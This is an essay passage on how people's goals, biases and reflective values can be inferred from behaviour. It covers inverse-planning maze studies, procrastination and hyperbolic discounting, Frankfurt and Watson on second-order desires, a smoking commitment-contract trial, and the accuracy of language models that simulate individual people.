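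Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, present the method as a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance. It relies on Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

probability of a goal, given the actions ∝ probability of the actions, given the goal × probability of the goal beforehand

Baker and colleagues worked out how probable a path is for each goal by assuming that agents usually take the shortest route but sometimes stray from it.

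They then tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, which the researchers described as an intelligent alien, move through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that was a shortcut to goal B. If the alien walked around the wall instead, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's last few steps fitted both, because an alien that wanted B would probably have used the gap.

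In a second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. In a third, they watched an alien make up to four trips and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If it had made the same large detour each time, they expected it to do so again. Similarly, if someone always goes a few blocks out of their way after work, we expect them to keep doing it, probably to stop for groceries.

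The table shows how closely the predictions of four models correlated with people's answers.

| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The alien wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

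The last model does not use the path as a whole, yet it did almost as well as the best one in the first experiment. It did much worse at predicting a new route, which depends on knowing what the alien wanted across several trips. No model was best in all three experiments, so people seem to adjust the kind of goal they attribute. Baker and colleagues found that in each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also best explained the aliens' movements.

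These results are good evidence that people take something like the intentional stance. They are weaker evidence that the stance gives correct predictions, because the aliens were imaginary and the models were tested only on whether they agreed with human observers. Later work has tested similar models on human behaviour. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* replaces random error with a limit on how much planning a person can do. This model did at least as well as one with random error at inferring people's destinations from their routes and at predicting moves in human chess games.

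### Six days of delay

We can apply Bayes' rule to the student. Suppose that on any given day, a student who cares about the paper puts it off with probability 0.1, and a student who does not care puts it off with probability 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative. If we start out thinking that the two kinds of student are equally likely, the odds against caring after six days of delay are:

0.9⁶ / 0.1⁶ = 9⁶ = 531,441 to 1

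We reach this extreme conclusion because we assumed that everyone who cares works promptly. Now add a student who cares but procrastinates, and who puts the paper off with probability 0.8 each day. The odds against this student, compared with the one who does not care, are:

0.9⁶ / 0.8⁶ = 1.125⁶ ≈ 2 to 1

If all three kinds of student were equally likely at the start, there is now about a one in three chance that the student cares. That chance depends on how common we think procrastinators are. If we had thought they were a tenth as common as students who do not care, the odds would be about 20 to 1 against the student caring, still far below half a million to 1.

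The student who starts a paper promptly and the one who puts it off want the same thing. They differ in their *planner*, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. A predictor can find a want behind behaviour that seems to contradict it only by considering the right kind of planner.

### Why someone who cares might wait

*Hyperbolic discounting* is a common explanation of procrastination. People generally give less weight to costs and rewards that are further away. On this account, the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

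value now = full value / (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures how impatient someone is. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, give an example of the kind of behaviour this can explain. Suppose you must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. They think that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on 1 February, but that most people would put the work off when 1 April arrived. The formula gives this result if k is 0.02 per day:

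| Date of the choice | How bad seven hours on 1 April seems | How bad eight hours on 15 April seems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 7 / (1 + 0.02 × 59) = 3.21 | 8 / (1 + 0.02 × 73) = 3.25 |
| 1 April | 7 | 8 / (1 + 0.02 × 14) = 6.25 |

Someone who discounted the future by a fixed percentage per day would not change their mind like this. The two dates are always fourteen days apart, so this person would prefer the same one whenever they compared them.

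O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish between *naive* people, who do not foresee changing their minds, and *sophisticated* people, who do. A naive student can put off a paper every day while sincerely believing they will write it tomorrow. A sophisticated student with the same impatience knows they may want to put it off again tomorrow, so they tend to start sooner.

### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans used hyperbolic discounting in a simulation of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work takes one unit of effort on the day she does it. She later gets a reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, or nothing if she misses the deadline. Two models received her choices one day at a time and estimated how much she wanted the reward.

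The first model assumed that Alice was rational apart from random errors. If she made no errors, she would do the task on the first day or never, since she gains nothing by waiting. Her first day of waiting therefore suggests that the reward is worth less to her than the effort, and each further day adds evidence for this. After six days, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task.

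Alice then did the task on the last possible day, and the model's estimate of how much she wanted the reward jumped back to roughly where it had been before she did anything. No perfectly rational person would behave as she did, whatever they wanted, so the whole sequence counted as random error in the model and gave almost no evidence of what she wanted.

The second model allowed that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, and estimated her impatience along with her wants. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring. According to Steinhardt and Evans, the gap between the two models would be even bigger if she had more days to complete the task.

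Random error is a poor substitute for a specific bias because it has no direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and misses it anyway. We assume the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, because we know people tend to underestimate work. A model with only random error would give us no reason to prefer this explanation to the idea that the student wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work.

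Steinhardt and Evans decided in advance what Alice would do, so their simulation does not show that hyperbolic discounting is why real students procrastinate. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, studied 84 students who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester. Students who discounted future money more steeply in a separate test tended to put in their hours later, but the correlation was only 0.28. Discounting did not significantly predict the day they finished.

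How much people discount future effort may matter more. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022) gave people ten administrative forms to return within 30 days. People tended to take longer if a task seemed much less effortful to them when they could do it later.

Some students may delay without changing their minds. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, simulated students with the same seven-hour requirement. A student who discounted the future at a constant rate and expected no reward until the end of the semester could consistently plan to do the work late. Another might be waiting for an interesting study. Chebolu and Dayan found that several explanations could produce patterns like those of the real students.

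This makes it harder to infer a planner from delay alone, but the inference can still be informative. *Now or later* fitted a model of discounting, effort and the chance of successfully completing work to students' progress over the semester. The inferred discount rates correlated with those from a separate test about money. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that behaviour alone is generally not enough to determine what a hyperbolic discounter wants.

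### The walkers and the doughnut shop

An earlier paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), describes a model that infers people's wants, beliefs and biases together. One example is set in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive walker takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a doughnut shop just before reaching it. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

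Suppose a meal at the café is worth 15 to the naive walker and a doughnut is worth 10, with k equal to 1 per step. When the doughnut shop is six steps away and the café is eight, the doughnut is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and the meal is worth 15/9, or about 1.7, so the walker heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth its full 10, but the meal is still two steps away and worth only 15/3 = 5.

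The naive walker's route is informative because someone who just wanted a doughnut would have gone to a closer doughnut shop. The walker must value the café more than the doughnut, or they would not have set out for the café. But they can't value it so much more that they would have resisted the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues also included other explanations in their model, such as that the walker did not know about the closer branch. The model used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of wants, beliefs and biases. The researchers compared its results with human judgements in three experiments.

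In the first, 120 people had already seen the walker make two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew the walker had accurate information about the shops. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes, ahead of a desire for variety or a long walk.

In the second experiment, people saw just one route, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the walker was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. The model's three most likely explanations for each route matched the participants', but mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. So people favoured temptation when they had reason to think that the walker usually wanted something else, rather than as the default explanation of an odd route.

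In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone go to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The café trip followed the sophisticated walker's longer route. The model gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 percent of participants said the person did. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as random error.

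The closeness of 54 and 59 is not very impressive, because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence, and with a seven-point margin of error, the participants could have been evenly split. But if they had only counted visits, nearly all would have chosen doughnuts. About half evidently thought the longer route revealed more about what the person wanted than the two visits to the doughnut shop did.

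Like the maze experiments, this study used human judgement as the standard, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that other standards are needed. One alternative is to simulate people whose characteristics the researchers already know. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) did this in *More than Irrational*, using agents that forgot things as they navigated. Their method accurately recovered the agents' memory limits from fewer than 100 steps.

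### When knowing the preference improves the forecast

On most days, knowing that the student secretly cares about the paper hardly helps to predict what they will do. A procrastinator who cares waits with probability 0.8 and a student who does not care waits with probability 0.9, so someone who mistakes one for the other will still predict that the student waits.

Suppose, however, that on the last day the procrastinator writes the paper with probability 0.9 and the student who does not care writes it with probability 0.1. After eight days without a paper, a predictor who had never considered procrastinators would give the student about a 10 percent chance of writing it. A predictor who had started out thinking all three kinds of student equally likely would give a 32 percent chance. If the student writes the paper, the odds become about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the student being a procrastinator.

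We can score the two descriptions with log loss, where a lower total is better:

does not care: 8 × 0.105 + 2.303 = 3.15

cares but procrastinates: 8 × 0.223 + 0.105 = 1.89

The correct description of this student has the better total score because it predicts the last day better. But it predicts each day of waiting slightly worse, so with 19 or more such days before the deadline, its total would be worse. A more realistic model, in which procrastinators rarely work early and become more likely to start as the deadline approaches, could keep its advantage for longer.

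A new temptation can also distinguish people who have behaved alike so far. If a friend offers a concert ticket for the last night before the deadline, a student who does not care about the paper has no reason to refuse, but a procrastinator who would have accepted the same offer on day three might stay in and write.

Knowing the walker's stable preference also helps a predictor when a temptation disappears. If the doughnut shop near the café closes, a predictor who has identified that preference will expect the naive walker at the café, while one who thinks the walker simply likes doughnuts will expect them at the shop's other branch. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used inferred goals in this way in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to predict how an agent would act when its surroundings changed.

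An optional early deadline would further distinguish the students. A student who does not care has no reason to accept one, and a naive procrastinator sees no need for it because they expect to start tomorrow. A sophisticated procrastinator might accept, and to predict this we have to attribute to them both a lasting desire to get the paper written and a belief that they will otherwise keep putting it off.

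Attributing a preference to the student adds little to our prediction when we have good records of similar situations. If the student has written twenty papers, all on the last night, we can expect the same of the next one without asking why. Even in an unfamiliar situation, the preference may not help us predict what the student will do if people with different wants would act alike.

These models attribute stable preferences, since throughout the nine days the student wants the paper written, and the walker prefers the café across several trips. They do not need to attribute reflective values. The café's higher number means only that the walker chooses it when both places are far enough away, not that they approve of eating there. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it is usually natural to judge people's choices by their long-run preferences, but accept that this is a problem in principle, because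 a person's preferences at different times conflict. For predicting what the walker will do, the desire for a doughnut at the shop door matters as much as the preference for the café.

A reflective value may not improve predictions. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if he had access to a treatment that always worked. He might be in denial about the health effects, or believe that he would inevitably start again. The theory that Bob values smoking makes correct predictions about what he would do in a wide range of situations, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that it could still be false.

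## The smoker who pays to be stopped

Unlike Bob, some smokers deposit money that they will lose if they smoke, which suggests that they disapprove of their own craving. If nobody could predict this behaviour without attributing that disapproval to them, predicting people would sometimes require attributing reflective values.

### Addicts who take the same drug

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described disapproval of this kind in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*). He imagines addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The *willing addict* is delighted with his and wants to keep it.

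Both men want the drug. The unwilling addict also wants not to take it, and he wants that desire to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. The willing addict has one too, but he wants to act on his desire for the drug.

Someone predicting only whether the two men will take the drug tonight could ignore this difference. It matters more when the men have a chance to change their situation.

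| Opportunity | Unwilling addict | Willing addict |
|---|---|---|
| A cure that removes the craving | Accepts it | Refuses it |
| A way home that avoids the dealer | Takes it | Keeps to his usual route |
| A vote on banning the drug | Supports the ban | Opposes it |
| The craving begins to fade | Is relieved | Tries to strengthen it again |

Frankfurt mentions only the willing addict's response to a fading craving, but the other predictions follow from his descriptions. Some smokers behave like the unwilling addict. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) cites evidence that some buy single packs instead of cartons to ration themselves, and that people likely to smoke report being happier after tobacco-control laws pass.

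A third addict makes these acts harder to interpret. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*, because he does not care which of his desires he acts on. He may still reason well about how to get what he wants. He might avoid his dealer because he dislikes the drug's after-effects, without ever asking himself whether he wants to act on his craving.

### Wanting, valuing and the simplest explanation

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objects that second-order desires are just more desires. A person could be as indifferent to which of them wins as the wanton is to his first-order desires. Watson thinks the important distinction is between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good about doing so. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and aims they would say make up a good and defensible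 life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves.

On this view, people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. A smoker might decide it is worth giving up cigarettes to see her grandchildren grow up, without thinking about her craving. Her judgment would be a reflective value even though it is not about a desire.

Watson admits that it is hard to define valuing by how people behave, because valuing something partly consists in being disposed to try to get it, and the player's urge to hit his opponent is also a disposition to act. Still, if a supposed value never inclined someone to do anything, Watson would take that as evidence that they did not hold it.

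To decide when to attribute the more complicated kind of desire, Dennett proposes in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) that we attribute the simplest beliefs and desires that will account for the behaviour. He adapts this rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice to attribute no more mind to an animal than its behaviour requires.

Dennett applies the rule to a dog that wanted the chair her owner was sitting in. She whimpered without success, then scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She may only have learned that he comes to the door when she scratches, which is enough to explain what she did without supposing that she wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. This simpler explanation would have been much less plausible if she had done something new, such as running to the window and growling.

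Dennett agrees with Frankfurt that second-order volitions are special to persons. He describes acting on one as using arguments, threats and bribes on oneself, as one would on another person. David C. Wilson points out that, to be consistent, Dennett must apply the same practical test to these desires as to any others. A smoker who puts down a deposit that she loses if she smokes is threatening herself, so her case is a good one for this test.

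### A bank account for people who want to quit

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied 2,000 smokers on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. Staff from a local bank approached people in the street, briefly surveyed those who smoked regularly, and assigned them to groups at random. They offered 781 smokers a special savings account, gave 603 a card with a picture of the harm that smoking does, and kept 616 as a control group.

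A smoker could open the account with 50 pesos, or about one US dollar. In most cases a bank employee then offered to visit every week to collect more. The account paid no interest, and nobody could withdraw money for six months. The bank then returned all the money to smokers who passed a urine test for nicotine. If they failed or did not take the test, the bank gave their money to charity.

Only 83 people, or 11 percent, signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Fifty-four of the 83 failed the test and lost their money.

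The bank also tried to test everyone else. At six months, smokers who had received the offer were 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on the assumptions made about people who weren't tested. At twelve months the difference was 3.4 to 5.7 points. Roughly 9 to 15 percent of the control group were not smoking at that point. The later result is more convincing because people had only a day or two's notice of the test and no one still had a deposit to lose.

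The true effect may be smaller than these estimates. An increase of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people would mean about 27 extra successes, but only 21 of the people who signed passed at twelve months. Some of those 21 would probably have quit anyway. Either chance inflated the estimate or the offer helped some people who turned it down.

A smoker's wish to quit was a weak predictor of whether they would sign the contract. Giné and colleagues report that 86 percent of those who signed had said they wanted to stop at some time in their lives, but so had 72 percent of those who declined. So about 12 percent of the smokers who wanted to stop signed, compared with about 6 percent of the others. A forecaster who ignored what people wanted and predicted that nobody would sign would have been right 89 percent of the time.

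When the researchers considered all the answers together, expecting to quit within six months still clearly predicted signing, but wanting to quit did not. Combined, the answers explained only about a tenth of the variation in who signed.

People could also sign for reasons that had little to do with their view of smoking. Three years later, one man told an interviewer that he had joined at first to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer.

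### Paying without a second-order desire

Suppose that a cigarette gives a smoker called Rosa 3 units of pleasure now and costs her 5 units of health and money later. Suppose also that anything later counts half as much to her as anything now, which is a simpler version of the discounting that can explain why students put off papers. Today she compares:

pleasure now: 3

cost later: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

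She smokes. But both the pleasure and the cost of tomorrow's cigarette are still in the future, so today she counts both at half:

tomorrow's cigarette, seen from today: 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1

Rosa would therefore pay up to 1 unit today to prevent herself from smoking tomorrow, and she might even be smoking when she signs the contract. To predict this, we attribute to her desires for pleasure, health and money, and a belief that she will smoke tomorrow unless something stops her. We do not need to suppose that she disapproves of her craving, so she could be a wanton who plans ahead.

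This explanation of why people restrict themselves goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he suggested in 1956 that people have to deal strategically with changes they foresee in their own preferences.

We can use the same numbers to work out how large a deposit Rosa needs. Tomorrow she will gain 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 by smoking. Because she would lose the deposit later, it will count for only half its value, so it must be larger than 1 to stop her. If it does stop her, she gets it back, so the contract costs her very little.

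They can also explain why so many people signed and then failed. Imagine that Rosa slightly overestimates her self-control, and thinks that tomorrow she will count later costs at 0.55 of their full weight. She then makes this calculation about a deposit of 0.5:

| | What Rosa expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from smoking tomorrow | 3 − 0.55 × 5 = 0.25 | 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.50 |
| Weight of losing the deposit | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
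| Result | She resists | She smokes and loses the deposit |

Chaloupka and colleagues measured this kind of mistake in 397 American smokers over twelve weeks. They asked the smokers how much they would value being paid not to smoke in future weeks, then observed whether the smokers abstained when offered the money. On average, participants overestimated their chance of abstaining by nearly 40 percentage points. Chaloupka and colleagues estimated that the average smoker gave later outcomes 0.67 of their full weight but expected to give them 0.85.

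Discounting may explain why Rosa pays, but not why she smokes and her neighbour doesn't. *Time Preference, Time Discounting, and Smoking Decisions* estimated people's discount rates for the near and distant future by asking about their willingness to have a colonoscopy. It found no evidence that these rates differed between smokers and non-smokers.

Dennett's rule favours the discounting explanation of the deposit, because it is simpler and predicts the same act. The discounting explanation also predicts that Rosa will accept a cure, avoid the shop that sells cigarettes, and vote for a ban that starts tomorrow, since each would stop her from smoking a cigarette that she values at −1. If the later harm were 2 instead of 5, she would value tomorrow's cigarette at 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 and would oppose the ban. So a predictor can reproduce most of the differences between Frankfurt's unwilling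 and willing addicts by changing one number.

### What the number 5 leaves out

That number combines everything Rosa has against smoking. *The Views and Experiences of Smokers Who Quit Smoking Unassisted* reviews interviews in which people gave several reasons for quitting. Some mentioned money, and some felt guilty about their children's health. One person disliked how much cigarettes controlled where they went and whom they saw, and said, "I wanted to be in control of my life."

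Ordinarily, three people with these different reasons might all have a later cost of 5 and behave alike. But they would behave differently if a company began selling a harmless cigarette that was just as addictive. A smoker who worried only about her health would switch to it and stop paying for help to quit, but one who hated being addicted would still want to quit.

To predict this, we have to divide the 5 into its parts. One part would be how much Rosa minds having a craving that controls her. We could enter this as an ordinary number in her utility function, but it would still represent a desire about her own desires. Here a second-order desire improves the forecast, and it passes Dennett's test.

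Smokers can also differ in which arguments move them. If Rosa learns that her smoke is harming her daughter's lungs, the later cost may rise from 5 to 8. If she learns that the tobacco company has deceived its customers, the cost may not change at all, although the same news might enrage a smoker who cares about her independence. The discounting model can use the new number once someone supplies it, but it cannot predict which argument will change that number. To predict that, a forecaster needs to know Rosa's reasons. Dennett thinks that only those who can give reasons for what they do can be argued into or out of doing it.

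The picture cards in the Philippine trial suggest that such arguments often change little. Smokers could choose from pictures that included a premature baby and a child on a respirator, and more than 99 percent accepted a card. Giné and colleagues found no significant effect on quitting. A year later, only about 40 percent of the people they reached remembered the cards and knew where theirs was. A forecaster who expected the cards to persuade nobody would have predicted well, but smokers could not discuss their objections with a card as they could with a friend or a doctor.

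Rosa's reasons also matter for predicting what she will say. The discounting model predicts that she will sign, but not how she will answer if her sister asks why she gave a bank money she might never get back. To predict her answer, though, it may be enough to know which reasons she is willing to give, whether or not they are why she signed.

Shame is harder to use as evidence. In another essay in Watson's anthology, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes weighing desires for convenience from judging some of them unworthy. Someone who puts off lunch to go swimming has nothing against being hungry, but someone who resists the urge to run away because it would be cowardly objects to the urge itself. If Rosa thinks the harms of smoking outweigh the pleasure, she has no special reason to hide a lapse. If she thinks smoking is degrading, she may lie about it or avoid people who would smell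 the smoke.

But she might do the same because she wants other people to think well of her. In the trial, 12 percent of smokers signed up when the bank offered to send a collector every week, compared with 4 percent when they had to take their deposits to a branch. Giné and colleagues suggest that some clients may have wanted the visits so that they would be embarrassed to smell of smoke, though the visits were also more convenient than going to a branch.

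Secret shame would be better evidence of a reflective value, since nobody else's opinion is at stake. Suppose Rosa smokes alone at midnight and then throws the rest of the packet away in disgust. Even this is not decisive, because under the discounting model she also has a reason to get rid of tomorrow's cigarettes.

Trying to remove a craving doesn't always involve a judgement about it, either. Watson notes that an unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant, which gives a person a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it, taking tranquillisers or having a cold shower. Rosa might go to a hypnotist just to relieve the discomfort, as she might take an aspirin for a headache.

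Frankfurt has a clearer example of behaviour we can't predict without attributing a second-order desire. A doctor who treats drug addicts wants to feel their craving to understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he may arrange things so that he can't. A model with only pleasures and later harms would not predict that someone would try to acquire a craving and make it impossible to satisfy. We can predict it if we attribute to the doctor a desire to have the craving and a desire to help his patients.

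### When people think they ought to quit

*The role of desire, duty and intention in predicting attempts to quit* (2011) found that smokers' wanting to stop and intending to stop each predicted later attempts, but thinking that they ought to stop did not. When smokers had a sense of duty and only one of the other two, wanting or intending no longer predicted attempts, though wanting and intending together still did.

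This does not necessarily show that a forecaster should ignore reflective values. A smoker can believe that she ought to stop because her doctor and family keep telling her so, and that belief may not reflect what she values. Watson describes a person whose upbringing has left them with an aversion to divorce, though they see no justification for staying married. He does not count this aversion as one of the person's values.

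A common questionnaire has a similar problem. *Does consistent motivation to stop smoking improve the explanation of recent quit attempts beyond current motivation?* describes how smokers choose one of seven statements about stopping. The second, just above not wanting to stop at all, is "I think I should stop smoking but don't really want to". Watson thinks that judging something good already involves some desire for it, so someone who valued stopping in his sense would want to stop at least a little. A smoker who chooses this answer may be reporting a rule she has often heard and doesn't care much about.

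Smokers don't always need strong motives to quit either. One study in the review of people who quit unassisted found that people can stop smoking even with very little motivation. A forecaster who relied on what smokers cared about would miss some of the people who quit.

### The values someone holds now

A forecaster who does attribute reflective values to people needs to know the values they hold now, even hasty or mistaken ones. Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions without serious thought about what is at stake. Watson sets a somewhat higher standard, which is what a person values in a cool moment without self-deception. *Ideal reflection* is a much more demanding standard, based on what someone would endorse if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them perfectly.

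Suppose Rosa's brother smokes because he believes it keeps him slim, and he has decided that being slim matters more to him than living past seventy. After ideal reflection, he might conclude that he had been foolish. But if someone from the bank offers him the account tomorrow, he will probably refuse it. A forecaster who attributed that conclusion to him now would wrongly expect him to sign.

The time of day may matter too. Watson observes that a desire can temporarily change what a person judges worthwhile. After dinner, when she badly wants a cigarette, Rosa may sincerely say that life is short and smoking is one of its pleasures. The next morning she may regret having thought so. To predict whether she will sign, a forecaster needs to know which opinion she will have when the offer comes.

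If her brother thinks again about smoking, the forecaster has to predict where his thinking will lead. That may depend on whom he talks to, what he reads, and how soon he gets tired of the subject. He could end up with a view he would reject if he knew more, and the forecaster would still need to predict that view.

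## Language models that simulate 1,052 real people

Before offering Rosa's brother an account, the bank could ask him at length about his life and opinions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did something similar with 1,052 American adults to find out whether a language model predicts people better after reading what they say about themselves.

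### Two hours of questions

Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script from an existing sociology project and added its own follow-up questions. It first asked for the story of the person's life, then asked about work, health, money, religion, politics and race. Participants' answers averaged about 6,500 words. They then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, played five games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

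To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They used GPT-4o at first and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the results below. For comparison, they made some simulations from demographics alone (age, gender, race, party and ideology) and others from the interview and survey answers combined. They always withheld the survey answer they wanted to predict, and they dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had also asked. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, so they have a stake in the results.

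| Test | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and survey answers | The same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey: answers matched | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality: correlation with the person's own profile | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Games: average error, from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The last column matters because people do not always agree with themselves. If someone changes a fifth of their answers in a fortnight, it seems unfair to expect a simulation to match them all. One can therefore *normalise* a simulation's accuracy by dividing it by the person's own consistency:

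interview: 69.4 / 79.5 = 87%

demographics only: 60.4 / 79.5 = 76%

The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for a normalised accuracy of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 percent for demographics, which would mean the interview adds roughly 15 percentage points.

Normalised figures can make a simulation sound better than it is. Always giving the most common answer would match 59.3 percent of the participants' survey answers, for a normalised accuracy of 75 percent. A stricter measure is how much of the gap a simulation closes between that baseline and the 79.5 percent that participants achieve themselves. Simulations based on demographics close about a twentieth of the gap, those based on the interview close half, and those based on both the interview and survey answers close two thirds.

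### Where the extra accuracy came from

Some of the improvement came from plain facts. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had a model check each transcript for the answers to the survey. It found 10.5 percent of the answers stated outright and another 31 percent implied. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which makes it easy to predict their answer to a question about having a supervisor at work without knowing what they want.

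In the transcripts, participants stated or implied only about a quarter of their answers on political, social and moral attitudes. For the rest, the model had to work from more general remarks, such as inferring a participant's view on the death penalty from her comment that she was liberal on almost everything. This is closer to attributing a reflective value to her and working out what else she would endorse.

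But a program with no theory of people did about as well when it had enough data. The researchers trained a set of decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple questions, to predict a person's answer to each survey question from their demographics and other survey answers. When trained on about 840 other participants, the trees matched 72.6 percent of the person's answers. With only 25 participants, they matched 57.6 percent, which is worse than always giving the most common answer. The language model matched 72.8 percent without seeing anyone else's answers to the question. Its general knowledge of people made up for the missing data, as theories of choice did for gambles when data were scarce.

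Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Sol also raised the accuracy of the interview simulations by 5 percentage points, to 70 percent, on a sample of 50 participants. The participants themselves matched 80 percent of their own earlier answers.

### Saying and doing

The interviews did not help in the games, the only part of the table in which participants' choices could cost them money. In the trust game, a player decides how much of a sum to send to a stranger. The experimenters triple that amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Participants sent 68 percent of their money on average, while the simulations with the most information about them sent 52 percent.

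The interview simulations barely distinguished generous people from selfish ones. Across participants, the simulated choices in each game correlated with the real ones at only 0.11, compared with about 0.57 for survey questions with ordered answers. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44, so even their earlier choices would have predicted their later ones only roughly. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, with only demographics as input. It predicted the same play for everyone, yet its average error of 0.25 was lower than that of the simulations given all the available information.

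One possible reason is that the interviewer never asked about anything like these games. When a model searched the transcripts for clues to how people would play, it found some in only 5.5 percent of cases. Another possible reason is that participants described their values honestly but acted on them less once money was at stake. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them under different incentives. Milgram's forecasters had the same difficulty, since they knew that people object to hurting strangers but not how much that objection would affect their behavior in his laboratory.

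Even the survey's questions about behaviour measure only what people say they do. One participant told the interviewer, "I usually vote in every election." She will probably say on the survey that she voted in 2016, and a simulation that predicts this answer will score a point whether or not she did. To predict such answers, a model needs to represent the values and habits a person reports. If these differ from the ones the person acts on, the model will score higher by using the reported ones.

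The five experiments instead measured how much a change in a story or task affected people on average. The simulations ranked these effects well but exaggerated them. The typical effect was 8.2 times too large when the simulations used only demographics, and still 4.9 times too large when they used interviews and survey answers.

### Digital twins in new situations

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each *digital twin* was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 about personality and 34 about economic preferences. In an earlier study, these twins had a normalised accuracy of 88 percent. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, and compared 164 of their responses with their twins' responses.

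| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a share of the scale. On this measure, hundreds of answers about someone's personality and preferences did not make predictions significantly more accurate than demographics alone.

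The correlations did improve, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both. A model given more information might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the second model correctly identifies who feels less in control. This would be useful to a company deciding which customers to approach. The gain isn't large, though, because a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the differences between people.

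Twins did better on questions about personality and social understanding than on questions about politics or questions where one answer would make a person look good. They also answered more rationally than their human counterparts. They strongly tended to stick with the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. The new one is therefore the better test, just as moving the bar was a better test of Dennett's mouse.

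Better models do not seem to be enough. Most of these results came from GPT-4.1, but the researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. The best correlation from any version was 0.23.

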